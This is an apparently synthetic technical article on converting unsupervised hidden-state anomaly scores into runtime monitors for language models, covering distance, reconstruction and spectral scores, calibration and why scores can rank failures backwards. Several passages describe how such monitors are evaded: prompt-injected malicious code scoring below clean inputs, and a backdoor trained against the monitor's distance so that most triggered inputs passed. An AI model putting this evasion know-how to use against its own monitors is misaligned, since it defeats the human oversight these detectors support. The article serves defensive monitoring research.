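# Turning unsupervised hidden-state anomaly scores into usable monitoring signals

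## What a hidden-state anomaly score is and what a monitor needs from it

A hidden-state anomaly score is a number that measures how unusual a language model's internal activity is on one input, compared with its activity on ordinary inputs. Engineers compute these scores because some failures are hard to spot in the text. A jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safety training), a backdoor (a behaviour planted in training that a trigger sets off) or a confidently false answer can read normally, but engineers hope the model's internal activity will still look different. While the model is running, a runtime monitor uses such signals to decide whether to let an exchange through, send it to a reviewer or stop it. Getting from the score to that decision takes several steps, most of which are needed because the score measures only how unusual the activity is.

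### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vectors it receives. Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Check*, write this as

$$H_{l+1} = H_l + A_{l+1} + M_{l+1},$$

where $H_l$ holds the vectors of all tokens after layer $l$, $A$ is the contribution of attention (the mechanism by which a token draws on the tokens before it), and $M$ is the contribution of a small network that works on each token separately. The vector of one token after one layer is its hidden state, or activation.

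Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a text of 200 tokens produces 6,400 hidden states, or about 26 million numbers. Any score has to start by discarding most of this. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) averages the final-layer states over all tokens. Other methods keep only one token's hidden states, at one layer or at every layer.

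### Detectors that have never met the failure

The familiar way to read a property off a hidden state is a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples of, say, safe and unsafe requests. An unsupervised detector is fitted only to normal examples, called reference data, and scores each new input by how far it departs from a summary of them. Whether a detector is unsupervised depends on the data it is fitted to rather than its formula. *TrajGuard* (2026) uses the same distance as many unsupervised detectors, but it needs examples of the attack because it fits that distance to malicious hidden states as well as benign ones.

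The argument for doing without such examples is that nobody has all of them. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) points out that new attacks and categories of harm keep appearing after a classifier's training set is fixed. A detector fitted on normal data doesn't rely on a list of harms that can go out of date. But because it measures only how unfamiliar an input is, it flags unfamiliar harmless inputs as readily as harmful ones.

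The two can be combined. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) adds two unsupervised signals to a guard model (a language model trained to recognise bad exchanges): a distance in activation space, and perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. The combination caught more misaligned cases on every dataset but one, by 7 percentage points on average.

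### The main families of score

The workhorse is the Mahalanobis distance. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the reference hidden states and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. Then

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}.$$

Two dimensions are enough to see what this does. Suppose the reference data have mean $(5, 3)$, standard deviations 2 and 1, and a correlation of 0.8, so that

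$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1.6 \\ 1.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{1.44}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1.6 \\ -1.6 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The points $(7, 4)$ and $(7, 2)$ are offset from the mean by $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$, so both lie at the same ordinary distance from it, 2.24. For $(7, 4)$ the squared Mahalanobis distance is $(4 - 6.4 + 4)/1.44 = 1.11$, which gives $D = 1.05$. For $(7, 2)$ it is $(4 + 6.4 + 4)/1.44 = 10$, which gives $D = 3.16$. The second score is about three times as high because the two coordinates rise together in the normal data, and $(7, 2)$ breaks that pattern.

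A full covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries, more than most reference sets can pin down. The diagonal version ignores correlations and divides each coordinate by its own standard deviation:

$$D_{\text{diag}}(x) = \sqrt{\sum_j \left(\frac{x_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)^2}.$$

The diagonal form is stable and takes little compute, but in the example it scores both points 1.41, so the score no longer reveals the broken pattern. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) still bases its method, LCF, on this form, applying it to the difference between the hidden states of adjacent layers. The stated rationale is that the most informative anomalies occur in coordinates that vary little on clean inputs, and dividing by a small $\sigma_j$ magnifies them.

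Either version assumes that normal data form one cloud. *Rainproof* (2022) shows that hidden states in text generation form several, which is awkward, because a point in the empty space between two clouds may lie close to the overall mean and get a low score. A mixture density handles this by fitting $K$ Gaussian clouds with weights $\pi_k$ and scoring a point by how improbable it is under all of them together:

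$$s(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k).$$

With $K = 1$ this is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant.

Reconstruction error takes another route. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary of directions, and then tries to rebuild the original from them. In the notation of Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*,

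$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

Here $D$ is the dictionary, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the penalty with weight $\lambda$ keeps most entries of $z$ at zero. The simplest score is the error $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$. It rests on an assumption that the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) spells out: a model trained on normal data will rebuild normal samples better than anomalies. An odd input may also be rebuilt tolerably well with an odd choice of dictionary items, so Suresh and colleagues add a second term,

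$$F(x) = \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{s} + \sum_i w_i z_i, \qquad w_i = \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i},$$

in which $s$ stands for the median training error and $p_i$ for the share of training examples on which item $i$ is active, so that rarely used items weigh heavily. Their cleanest test used a small model trained only on stories without typing errors. When they put a typo into every word, the number of active items rose by nearly 30%.

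The last family needs no reference data to compute. It describes the shape of a single response. Stack the hidden states of its $m$ tokens at layer $l$ into a matrix $\mathbf{H}_l$ with one row per token, and form the Gram matrix $\mathbf{G}_l = \mathbf{H}_l \mathbf{H}_l^\top$, the $m \times m$ table of inner products between tokens, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_m$. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, compare three statistics:

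$$\text{hidden score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \log \lambda_i, \qquad \text{matrix entropy} = -\sum_{i=1}^m q_i \log q_i, \quad q_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j},$$

$$\text{attention score} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log (A_l^i)_{jj}.$$

The hidden score is the log of the volume that the token vectors span, per token. Matrix entropy is low when a few directions dominate and high when the vectors scatter. These two scores can disagree. Eigenvalues of $(4, 4)$ give a hidden score of 1.39 and an entropy of 0.69, while $(28, 4)$ gives 2.36 and 0.38, because the volume is larger but the spread is less even. Doubling the length of every token vector raises the hidden score but does not change matrix entropy. The attention score is computed from the attention weights $A_l^i$ of the layer's $n$ attention heads and measures how strongly each token attends to itself.

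### AUROC, and the rate that matters in use

The AUROC is the probability that a random bad input scores higher than a random normal one, with ties counted as half. For example, if three normal inputs score 1, 2 and 4 and two bad inputs score 3 and 9, the bad input scores higher in five of the six pairs (all but 3 against 4), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfectly reversed one has an AUROC of 0.

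A deployed monitor needs a threshold $\tau$ and flags every input that scores above it. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad cases above $\tau$, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal inputs above it. With $\tau = 4$, the monitor catches one of the two bad cases and raises no false alarms. With $\tau = 2.5$, it catches both but flags one in three normal inputs. Because normal inputs far outnumber bad ones, researchers often report the TPR at a fixed low FPR, typically 5%. Even that rate is still high for a monitor that sees a million normal requests a day, since it would raise 50,000 false alarms daily.

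The two measures can rank detectors in opposite orders. On Ministral 8B, Chen and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.892 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.829 for a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal data. At 5% FPR, however, the Mahalanobis distance caught 46% of the unsafe cases and the support vector machine caught 69%. A supervised linear probe caught 96%. A monitor with an AUROC near 0.9 may therefore miss more than half of the unsafe cases.

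How well the scores work depends heavily on the setting. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. They fitted a Mahalanobis detector to the outputs of probes at all layers, using only Alice's easy questions, and it separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) suspected that detectors in this set-up were partly reacting to the name. When they replaced the two names with sixteen of each type, a Mahalanobis detector did the same or worse on every dataset except one. For Llama 3.1 8B, their detectors had an average AUROC of 0.97 on questions about squaring numbers and 0.49, about chance,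 on questions about city populations. Changing the formula rarely improved results on a hard dataset. Across datasets and layers, the results of the Mahalanobis distance and of the local outlier factor, a score based on the density around a point's neighbours, correlated at 0.97.

### What the raw score lacks

To act on a score, an operator must know whether high or low values indicate a failure. An unsupervised detector treats high scores as bad, but some failures score lower than normal cases. Mallen and colleagues met a similar problem with probes trained without labels. The method finds a line that separates true from false statements, but they needed labelled examples to determine which side was true.

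Scores also need a common scale, but distances in different spaces do not share one. If normal data were exactly Gaussian, fewer than 1% of points would lie beyond the distance of 3.16 in the two-dimensional example, while an ordinary point in 4,096 dimensions would lie at about 64. Scores also shift with layer, topic and text length.

A monitor also needs a cut-off with a known false-positive rate. Hidden states are not Gaussian, so the cut-off has to come from the scores of real normal examples rather than from the Gaussian formula. Even those scores may give a misleading cut-off. Mallen and colleagues note that the right threshold depends on the relative harm of misses and false alarms, and that it may be hard to choose when the detector has learned from easy questions but should also treat honest answers to hard ones as normal.

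The decision must also arrive in time, which depends more on which token the score uses than on how fast it is computed. LCF uses the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Chen and colleagues use the last token of the response, when a chatbot that streams its output has already shown the user everything. Sriramanan and colleagues needed 0.22 seconds per example for the attention score over all 32 layers of Llama 2 7B and 2.72 seconds for the hidden score. These times are short, but both assume a finished response.

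### What calibration can and cannot repair

People use "calibration" for two different tasks. Threshold setting means choosing $\tau$ so that the false-positive rate meets a target, which can be done with normal inputs alone. Probability calibration means mapping the score to a probability that matches observed frequencies, so that about one in five inputs given 0.2 is bad. This requires labelled examples of both normal and bad inputs.

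Neither improves the ranking. Put the five scores through the strictly increasing function $g(s) = s/(1+s)$:

| Input | Raw score | After $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| normal | 1 | 0.50 |
| normal | 2 | 0.67 |
| bad | 3 | 0.75 |
| normal | 4 | 0.80 |
| bad | 9 | 0.90 |

The numbers now look like probabilities, but the AUROC is still 5/6 because $g(a) > g(b)$ holds exactly when $a > b$, so every pair keeps its order. The threshold moves from 4 to 0.80 and flags the same input. The logarithm, the square and Platt scaling (which fits an S-shaped curve to labelled examples) behave the same way as long as they are increasing. If the two bad cases had scored 1 and 2 and the normal ones 3, 4 and 9, the AUROC would be 0 before and after. Flipping the sign would fix that, but someone must first find out that the ranking is reversed.

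To rank the bad case at 3 above the normal one at 4, a monitor needs information besides the score, such as the topic of the input, the scores at other layers, or labels that show where the detector goes wrong. This largely fixes the order of the processing steps, which are normalisation, combination of layers, any correction with labels, thresholding, and action. Where scores arrive token by token, the monitor accumulates them before applying the threshold. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* follows a shorter version of this sequence. It computes a distance at each layer, standardises each distance, combines them into one score, and applies one cut-off. Standardising a single layer preserves that layer's ranking, because it is an increasing map, but it changes the layer's weight in the combined score and so can change the final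 ranking. The threshold has to be set after all these adjustments, because any later change to the score alters the false-positive rate that the threshold was meant to guarantee.

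## Why higher scores do not always mean worse behaviour

An operator who works through alerts from the highest score down assumes that the score is monotonic, meaning that a higher value always goes with a higher chance of the behaviour the monitor should catch. Whether that is true depends on two distributions. Let $f_{\text{norm}}(s)$ be the density of the score $s$ among normal inputs, $f_{\text{bad}}(s)$ its density among bad ones, and $\pi$ the share of bad inputs in the traffic. By Bayes' rule,

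$$P(\text{bad} \mid s) = \frac{\pi f_{\text{bad}}(s)}{\pi f_{\text{bad}}(s) + (1-\pi) f_{\text{norm}}(s)}.$$

This probability rises with $s$ exactly where the ratio $f_{\text{bad}}/f_{\text{norm}}$ rises. Reference data determine only $f_{\text{norm}}$, so fitting an unsupervised detector does not guarantee that the ratio rises.

Suppose normal scores follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If bad scores have mean 1 and the same standard deviation, the likelihood ratio of bad to normal at score $s$ is $e^{s-1/2}$, which always increases with $s$. If bad scores instead have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the ratio is $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{3s^2/8}$, which is 0.5 at $s = 0$ and about 15 at both $s = 3$ and $s = -3$. In this second case the AUROC is exactly 0.5, so the score looks useless even though a very high or very low value is strong evidence of bad behaviour.

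### Distance measures how unfamiliar an input is

The prompt-injection tests in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* give an example. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model has to process, such as an email or code. The tests compare each clean input with two altered copies, one with a harmless but unrequested instruction added and the other with malicious code added. The table shows the scores for one coding question, where the malicious line gives a remote attacker control of the machine.

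| Input | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean coding question | 4.24 | 4.66 | 6.12 |
| With an instruction to reply in a Caesar cipher | 16.47 | 30.73 | 24.94 |
| With the malicious line | 3.65 | 9.68 | 12.21 |
| Cut-off | 5.57 | 6.27 | 7.82 |

On all three models, the cipher instruction scores at least twice as high as the code that would compromise the machine. On Llama 3, the malicious version scores below the clean question and passes the monitor. Code is normal in a coding question, unlike a request for a cipher. When the malicious code was in an email, where it looks out of place, Llama 3's monitor caught all 100 cases. In coding questions it caught 43, and in 17 of the 100 pairs the malicious version scored no higher than the clean one. The gap between the two settings depends on the model, since the monitor on Qwen 2.5 14B caught every case in both.

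An anomaly score can respond more to unusual wording than to harmful content. The LCF paper includes a control set of 100 harmful requests with no jailbreak wording. On Llama 3, the monitor flagged 27% of these, not far above the 13–22% of normal inputs it flagged across models in the jailbreak tests. It flagged 92–100% of prompts that wrapped a harmful request in a well-known role-play template, so the template raised the score far more than the harmful request did. On Qwen 2.5 14B, the monitor flagged 92% of the plain harmful requests, which the paper interprets as a sign that the larger model distinguishes harmful content. That may be right, but the requests also differ in subject from the 200 ordinary instructions that defined normal, which could also explain the higher rate. Testing the monitor on harmless questions about weapons or poisons would separate the two explanations.

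Harmless input can also get a high anomaly score if the reference data contains nothing like it. LCF's standard reference set of general instructions did not transfer to emails or coding questions, so tests in those settings needed their own reference examples.

Bad behaviour can also score as normal if the model already misbehaves on clean inputs. One backdoored Llama 3 model in the LCF tests produced the attacker's chosen insult even without the trigger. Its "normal" hidden states therefore already contained the misbehaviour, the scores of clean and triggered inputs nearly overlapped, and 77% of the triggered inputs got through. The paper leaves this model out of its main average for Llama 3. Including it raises the average attack success rate from 4.2% to 9.4%. The exclusion is reasonable for a method that assumes a dormant backdoor, but an operator who calibrates on a model from an unknown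 source cannot check that assumption from the scores alone.

### Failures that push one statistic in opposite directions

Even if every bad input were unusual, it would not have to be unusual in the direction that raises the score. Yeats and colleagues built a dataset to find out which kinds of failure move which statistic. They started from 550 questions with numerical answers: 400 multiplications, 70 dates of historical events and 80 exercises in counting a repeated word. For each one they wrote a correct response that quotes the question and then gives the answer. They then damaged the exchange in five ways:

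- **Incorrectness:** they changed the number.
- **Under-confidence:** they inserted a modifier such as "maybe". At the strongest setting the inserted word was "not", which makes the response a denial more than an expression of doubt.
- **Irrelevance:** they put a different question in the prompt, at the strongest setting one from another subject.
- **Incoherence:** they repeated the response up to four times with inconsistent answers.
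- **Incompleteness:** they cut the response off early, at the strongest setting after 70% of its length.

The researchers then ran each finished exchange through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and recorded the model's hidden states and attention weights. This procedure, called teacher forcing, gives precise control over what is wrong with a response. But the model did not generate these failures, and its own errors may produce different patterns in its hidden states and attention weights.

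The next table gives the AUROCs for the most severe version of each failure, on a set that mixes the three subjects.

| Failure | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Under-confidence | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Irrelevance | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Incoherence | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Incompleteness | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

Mixing subjects partly explains the weak results for incorrectness. The hidden score's AUROC of 0.03 on incoherence means that almost every inconsistent response scored below almost every correct one. Each number in the table comes from the best of the model's 32 layers. This selection inflates a result like 0.57, but it makes 0.03 stronger evidence that the direction is reversed, because every other layer had an AUROC of 0.03 or lower. The direction can also depend on the subject. For incomplete responses,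 matrix entropy had an AUROC of 0.00 on multiplication, 0.33 on history and 0.50 on counting.

Reversing the hidden score's sign does not help, because it would raise the AUROC on incoherence from 0.03 to 0.97 but lower it on irrelevance from 0.94 to 0.06. Pooling the failures hides the problem, because the pooled AUROC is the weighted average of the separate AUROCs. If half the bad cases were irrelevant and half incoherent, the hidden score could reach at most $(0.94 + 0.03)/2 = 0.485$ at any layer. A developer who looked only at that number would discard a statistic that separates each type of failure almost perfectly.

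The formulas suggest why incoherence lowers the hidden score. Take a text of two tokens whose vectors have length 1 and stand at right angles. The Gram matrix has eigenvalues $(1, 1)$, so the hidden score is 0 and the matrix entropy is $\log 2 = 0.69$. Now repeat the text, so that each vector gains a near-copy with a cosine of 0.99 to the original. The eigenvalues become $(1.99, 1.99, 0.01, 0.01)$, and

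$$\text{hidden score} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(2\log 1.99 + 2\log 0.01\right) = -1.96, \qquad \text{matrix entropy} = 0.72.$$

Near-copies add tokens but almost no volume. The hidden score divides the log volume by the number of tokens, so it falls sharply. Matrix entropy is not divided by the number of tokens, and it rises slightly. The table shows both changes.

Repetition could also explain the result on irrelevance. Every response quotes a question, so a correct exchange contains the same question in both the prompt and the response. An irrelevant exchange contains two different questions, so it has fewer near-copies and a larger volume. Consistent with this, the hidden score detected irrelevance best at the first layer, where a token's vector still depends mostly on the word itself. This is an inference from the formulas and the template, which Yeats and colleagues did not set out to test.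 If it is right, the hidden score partly measures how little a text repeats itself, and a harmless text with many repeated lines would also score low.

### Two opposite readings of the same scores

Researchers also disagree about whether high or low scores signal a hallucination, meaning a false or unfounded statement by the model. Sriramanan and colleagues, who introduced the hidden and attention scores, associate hallucination with higher values of both, as do Yeats and colleagues. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, interpret both scores the opposite way. They treat a high hidden score as a sign of complete and reliable representations, and a weakening of each token's attention to itself as a possible sign of hallucination. Their hidden score differs slightly because they subtract the mean of the token vectors before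 measuring the spread, but that step does not obviously reverse its meaning. Their own summary table seems to fit Sriramanan and colleagues' interpretation of the hidden score better, since it links sparse spectral patterns, which would mean a small volume and so a low score, with factual coherence.

The experiments of Lu and colleagues do not show who is right. They tested a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on questions about RFCs, the documents that specify Internet protocols, with chains of reasoning that averaged more than 1,000 tokens. The spectral score based on hidden states had an AUROC of 0.50 ± 0.05, and the attention score 0.46 ± 0.07, both compatible with chance. The spectral score caught 92% of the hallucinations at its chosen cut-off, but its 62% accuracy on a balanced test set implies that it also flagged about 69% of the correct answers.

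Repetition may be part of the reason for the disagreement. Lu and colleagues found that reasoning chains with hallucinations returned to earlier steps 7 to 9 times on average, compared with 4 times for correct chains. When they fed the model false premises, it stated each key false claim about twice; the corresponding figure for correct chains was 1.3. If repetition lowers the hidden-state score, long hallucinated reasoning could score low even where a short wrong answer scores high. No experiment has tested this directly. For now, labelled cases that resemble the monitor's own traffic are needed to determine whether high or low scores indicate bad behaviour, because the direction reported in a paper may apply to a different kind of text.

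### Displacement and dispersion

The LCF paper distinguishes two ways an input's profile, the list of its standardised layer scores, can be abnormal. In displacement, the whole profile moves away from its normal centre. In dispersion, the layer scores scatter more widely around an unchanged centre. For example, with four layers and a normal centre of zero, $(2, 2, 2, 2)$ is displaced and $(2, -2, 2, -2)$ is dispersed.

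The paper argues that LCF detects displacement but misses dispersion, and that hallucination produces only dispersion. Its evidence comes from TruthfulQA, which has 817 multiple-choice questions about popular misconceptions. The paper compared LCF's score for each question with whether the model chose the right option. Reference and test questions came from the same set, so unfamiliar subject matter cannot explain the results. The AUROC for wrong answers was 0.57 on Llama 3, 0.58 on Qwen 2.5 and 0.475 on Gemma 2. Sorting the questions into four equal groups by score gives the following accuracies.

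| Model | Lowest scores | Second group | Third group | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.0% | 44.1% | 38.2% | 30.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 27.5% | 32.4% | 21.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37.7% | 38.2% | 34.8% | 42.9% |

On Qwen 2.5, accuracy falls steadily as the anomaly score rises, so the relationship is monotonic. On Llama 3, accuracy falls overall but rises in the middle of the score range. On Gemma 2, the questions with the highest scores have the highest accuracy.

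The paper then measured how widely the scores scatter across layers. On Llama 3 the average spread was 0.754 for questions answered wrongly and 0.666 for those answered correctly, a difference unlikely to arise by chance ($p = 0.0002$). The difference was smaller and borderline on Qwen 2.5 (0.721 against 0.678, $p = 0.06$), and there was none on Gemma 2. The paper also reports that wrong answers had 1.5 to 1.7 times the variance of correct ones, but these ratios are inflated because it calculates them only over layers where a statistical test had already found a difference (8 of 32 on Llama 3, 4 of 42 on Gemma 2). Only Llama 3 therefore provides strong evidence that scores scatter more widely for wrong answers.

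The claim that a Mahalanobis distance misses dispersion is also too strong. If bad profiles have covariance $\Sigma_{\text{bad}}$ and their mean differs from the normal one by $\delta$, the average squared distance is

$$\mathbb{E}[D^2] = \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma_{\text{bad}}) + \delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of normal profiles and $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The second term measures displacement, and the first grows when bad profiles are more spread out than normal ones. The profiles $(2, 2, 2, 2)$ and $(2, -2, 2, -2)$ lie equally far from zero in ordinary distance, but if neighbouring layers normally rise and fall together, the zigzag has the larger Mahalanobis distance. The near-chance AUROCs are better explained by the size of the effect. Even on Llama 3, the spread was only 13% wider for wrong answers.

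### Does the mean-shift finding contradict this?

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, seem to find the reverse, that hallucination shifts the centre of the hidden states without changing their spread. They gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters texts that ended in either a factual or a hallucinated answer, drawn from TruthfulQA and two dialogue datasets, and took the hidden state at the last token. They used the labels to compute the direction $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ between the means of the two groups. This direction lies in the space of hidden states, whereas the one in the formula above lies in the space of layer-score profiles. A text's position along $\delta$ separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.834. A regularised linear probe on all coordinates reached 0.952, and removing $\delta$ reduced detection to 0.499.

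The two results are compatible, because they concern different moments and different measurements. LCF reads the prompt before the model has answered, while Lee and colleagues read a text that already contains the answer. LCF also measures total distance without labels, and a shift along one direction barely changes a total distance. Suppose hidden states have 4,096 independent coordinates, each with variance 1. The squared distance of a normal point from the centre averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 4096} \approx 90.5$. Lee and colleagues found shifts of roughly 1.5 standard deviations along $\delta$. Such a shift adds $1.5^2 = 2.25$ to the squared distance, or 0.025 of its standard deviation. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, the AUROCs are approximately

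$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.5}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.86 \ \text{ along } \delta, \qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.025}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.51 \ \text{ for the distance}.$$

An unsupervised distance can be nearly useless even when there is a clear mean shift, because it adds the one direction that matters to thousands of others. A probe trained on labelled examples can isolate that direction.

The two claims would conflict only if both were true of the same hidden states, and Lee and colleagues' evidence against dispersion is mixed. Removing $\delta$ makes the two means equal, and a linear classifier will then usually fall to chance however much the spreads differ. They also compared the 20 largest eigenvalues of the two groups' covariance matrices and found correlations above 0.96. But correlation is unaffected by scale, so it would be exactly 1 even if every eigenvalue were 1.5 times as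 large for hallucinations. Their better evidence comes from a small neural network, which can use differences in spread as well as in means, yet matched the linear probe to within 0.002 in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

The direction of the shift also changes from one dataset to the next, which matters more for a monitor. The cosine between shifts from different datasets averaged 0.12 in absolute value, so they were close to perpendicular. When Lee and colleagues split TruthfulQA by question category, the cosine between the shifts in the two halves was 0.85. They take this contrast as evidence that different kinds of hallucination have different geometry. But the two halves share a format and a way of constructing false answers, so an artefact of the dataset would produce the same pattern. Under either explanation, a direction fitted on one dataset does little to predict the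 shift in another and may even point slightly the wrong way there.

The direction also did not carry over to answers that a model wrote itself. In a small test on TruthfulQA with Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the direction from the prepared answers had an AUROC of 0.477 on the model's own answers, and the cosine between the two shifts was −0.095. This test does not settle whether hallucinations in a model's own text shift the hidden states, spread them more widely, or do both.

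### Anomalies that lie too close to the centre

A distance-based detector treats the centre of the normal data as the safest possible place. In high dimensions, hardly any normal point is there. Let $x$ have $d$ independent coordinates from a standard Gaussian. Each $x_j^2$ has mean 1 and variance 2, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2 = d, \qquad \operatorname{Var}\,\|x\|^2 = 2d.$$

Near $\|x\| = \sqrt{d}$, a small change in the squared length changes the length by that amount divided by $2\sqrt{d}$. The standard deviation of the length is therefore about

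$$\frac{\sqrt{2d}}{2\sqrt{d}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71,$$

whatever the dimension. For $d = 4096$ the typical length is 64, and nearly all points lie between 62 and 66. The centre has the highest density of any point, yet a real example there would be about 90 standard deviations from the usual length. The density is highest at the centre, but the region around it has so little volume that almost no points fall in it.

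A foreign group of inputs with the same mean and 10% less variance in every coordinate has a typical length of $64\sqrt{0.9} = 60.7$, so nearly every foreign point lies closer to the centre than nearly every normal one. The AUROC of the distance is then close to 0, even though the two groups are easy to tell apart. A detector that flags lengths too far from 64 in either direction would catch the foreign points. At a 5% false-positive rate, it would flag lengths below 62.6 or above 65.4, so its upper cut-off is only slightly higher than the 65.2 of a one-sided detector.

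Real hidden states have correlated coordinates, which widens the shell. If the coordinates are jointly Gaussian with unit variance and correlations $\rho_{ij}$, the variance of the squared length is $2\sum_{i,j}\rho_{ij}^2$. Correlations of only 0.1 between all pairs raise the standard deviation of the length from 0.7 to about 4.6. The 10% reduction in variance would then be hard to detect, so whether low scores are informative depends on the model and the layer.

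Researchers working on images met this problem years earlier. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained density models on photographs of animals and vehicles, but the models gave higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to those photographs. They attributed this partly to the house-number images varying less and lying inside the distribution of the photographs, much like the foreign group above. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues proposed a typicality test, which flags a batch of inputs if its average likelihood is either too low or too high. The same year, Ren and colleagues compared each input's likelihood under the original model with its likelihood under a second model of general background features, so that features common to most images would cancel out.

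An attacker can also aim for low scores. In one test in the LCF paper, the attacker trained a backdoor with an added penalty on the distance the monitor measures. Under the strongest penalty, 76.5% of inputs with one type of trigger passed the monitor, compared with none under the weakest. For two other trigger types, the figures were 16.5% and 4%, so the penalty did not reliably produce evasion. Still, a low score is weaker evidence of safety when an attacker has had a chance to train against the monitor.

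### Kinks that are only noise

Some departures from a steady trend need no explanation beyond sample size. The rise in the middle of Llama 3's results on TruthfulQA, from 27.5% to 32.4%, is an example. Each of the four groups contains about $817/4 \approx 204$ questions, and an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For the difference between the two middle groups, this gives

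$$\sqrt{\frac{0.275 \times 0.725}{204} + \frac{0.324 \times 0.676}{204}} \approx 0.045.$$

The rise of 4.9 points is therefore about 1.1 standard errors. If the two groups had the same true accuracy, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 28% of the time. Because the other groups suggest a decline, a steady fall is a better comparison than equal accuracy. A straight line that falls by about 4 points per group fits the four Llama 3 values with a chi-square of 4.7 on 2 degrees of freedom ($p \approx 0.10$). The data are compatible with a steady fall but do not establish one.

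The same calculation separates the stronger findings from the weaker ones:

| Comparison | Change in accuracy | Standard error | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, lowest to highest scores | −17.8 points | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3, lowest to highest scores | −14.8 points | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3, second to third group | +4.9 points | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 2, lowest to highest scores | +5.2 points | 4.8 | 1.1 |

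The overall declines on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 are probably real. Gemma 2's apparent reversal is no better supported than the bump on Llama 3, and Gemma 2's AUROC of 0.475 is only about 1.2 standard errors below 0.5. Flipping the sign of the score for Gemma 2, or fitting a correction that follows Llama 3's bump, would be a mistake on this evidence. For a rise of 4.9 points to be two standard errors from zero, each group would need nearly 700 questions, or about 2,800 in all.

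Sampling error cannot explain the reversal that Yeats and colleagues found. Their mixed set had 225 correct responses. If it had the same number of incoherent ones, a score with no signal would have an AUROC of 0.50, with a standard error of about 0.03. The hidden score's AUROC was 0.03, about 17 standard errors lower.

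## Removing differences of topic, length and scale

An anomaly score can differ more between topics than between good and bad answers on the same topic. Pooling scores from such topics can hide or even reverse the relation between score and answer quality. In the following invented example, a model answers 100 questions on each of three topics, and every score lies within 0.4 of the value shown for its group.

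| Topic (invented data) | Good answers | Their score | Bad answers | Their score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 40 | 10 | 60 | 11 |
| History | 70 | 20 | 30 | 21 |
| Code | 90 | 30 | 10 | 31 |

Within each topic, every bad answer scores above every good one, so the AUROC is 1. When the topics are pooled, the bad answers average 16.0 and the good ones 22.5, and the AUROC falls to 0.385. The ranking reverses because most of the bad answers are about recipes, the topic with the lowest scores. A cut-off that flags 5% of the good answers would flag ten good answers about code and catch only the ten bad answers about code. Subtracting each topic's average score for good answers would put the bad answers near 1 and the good ones near 0, restoring the AUROC to 1.

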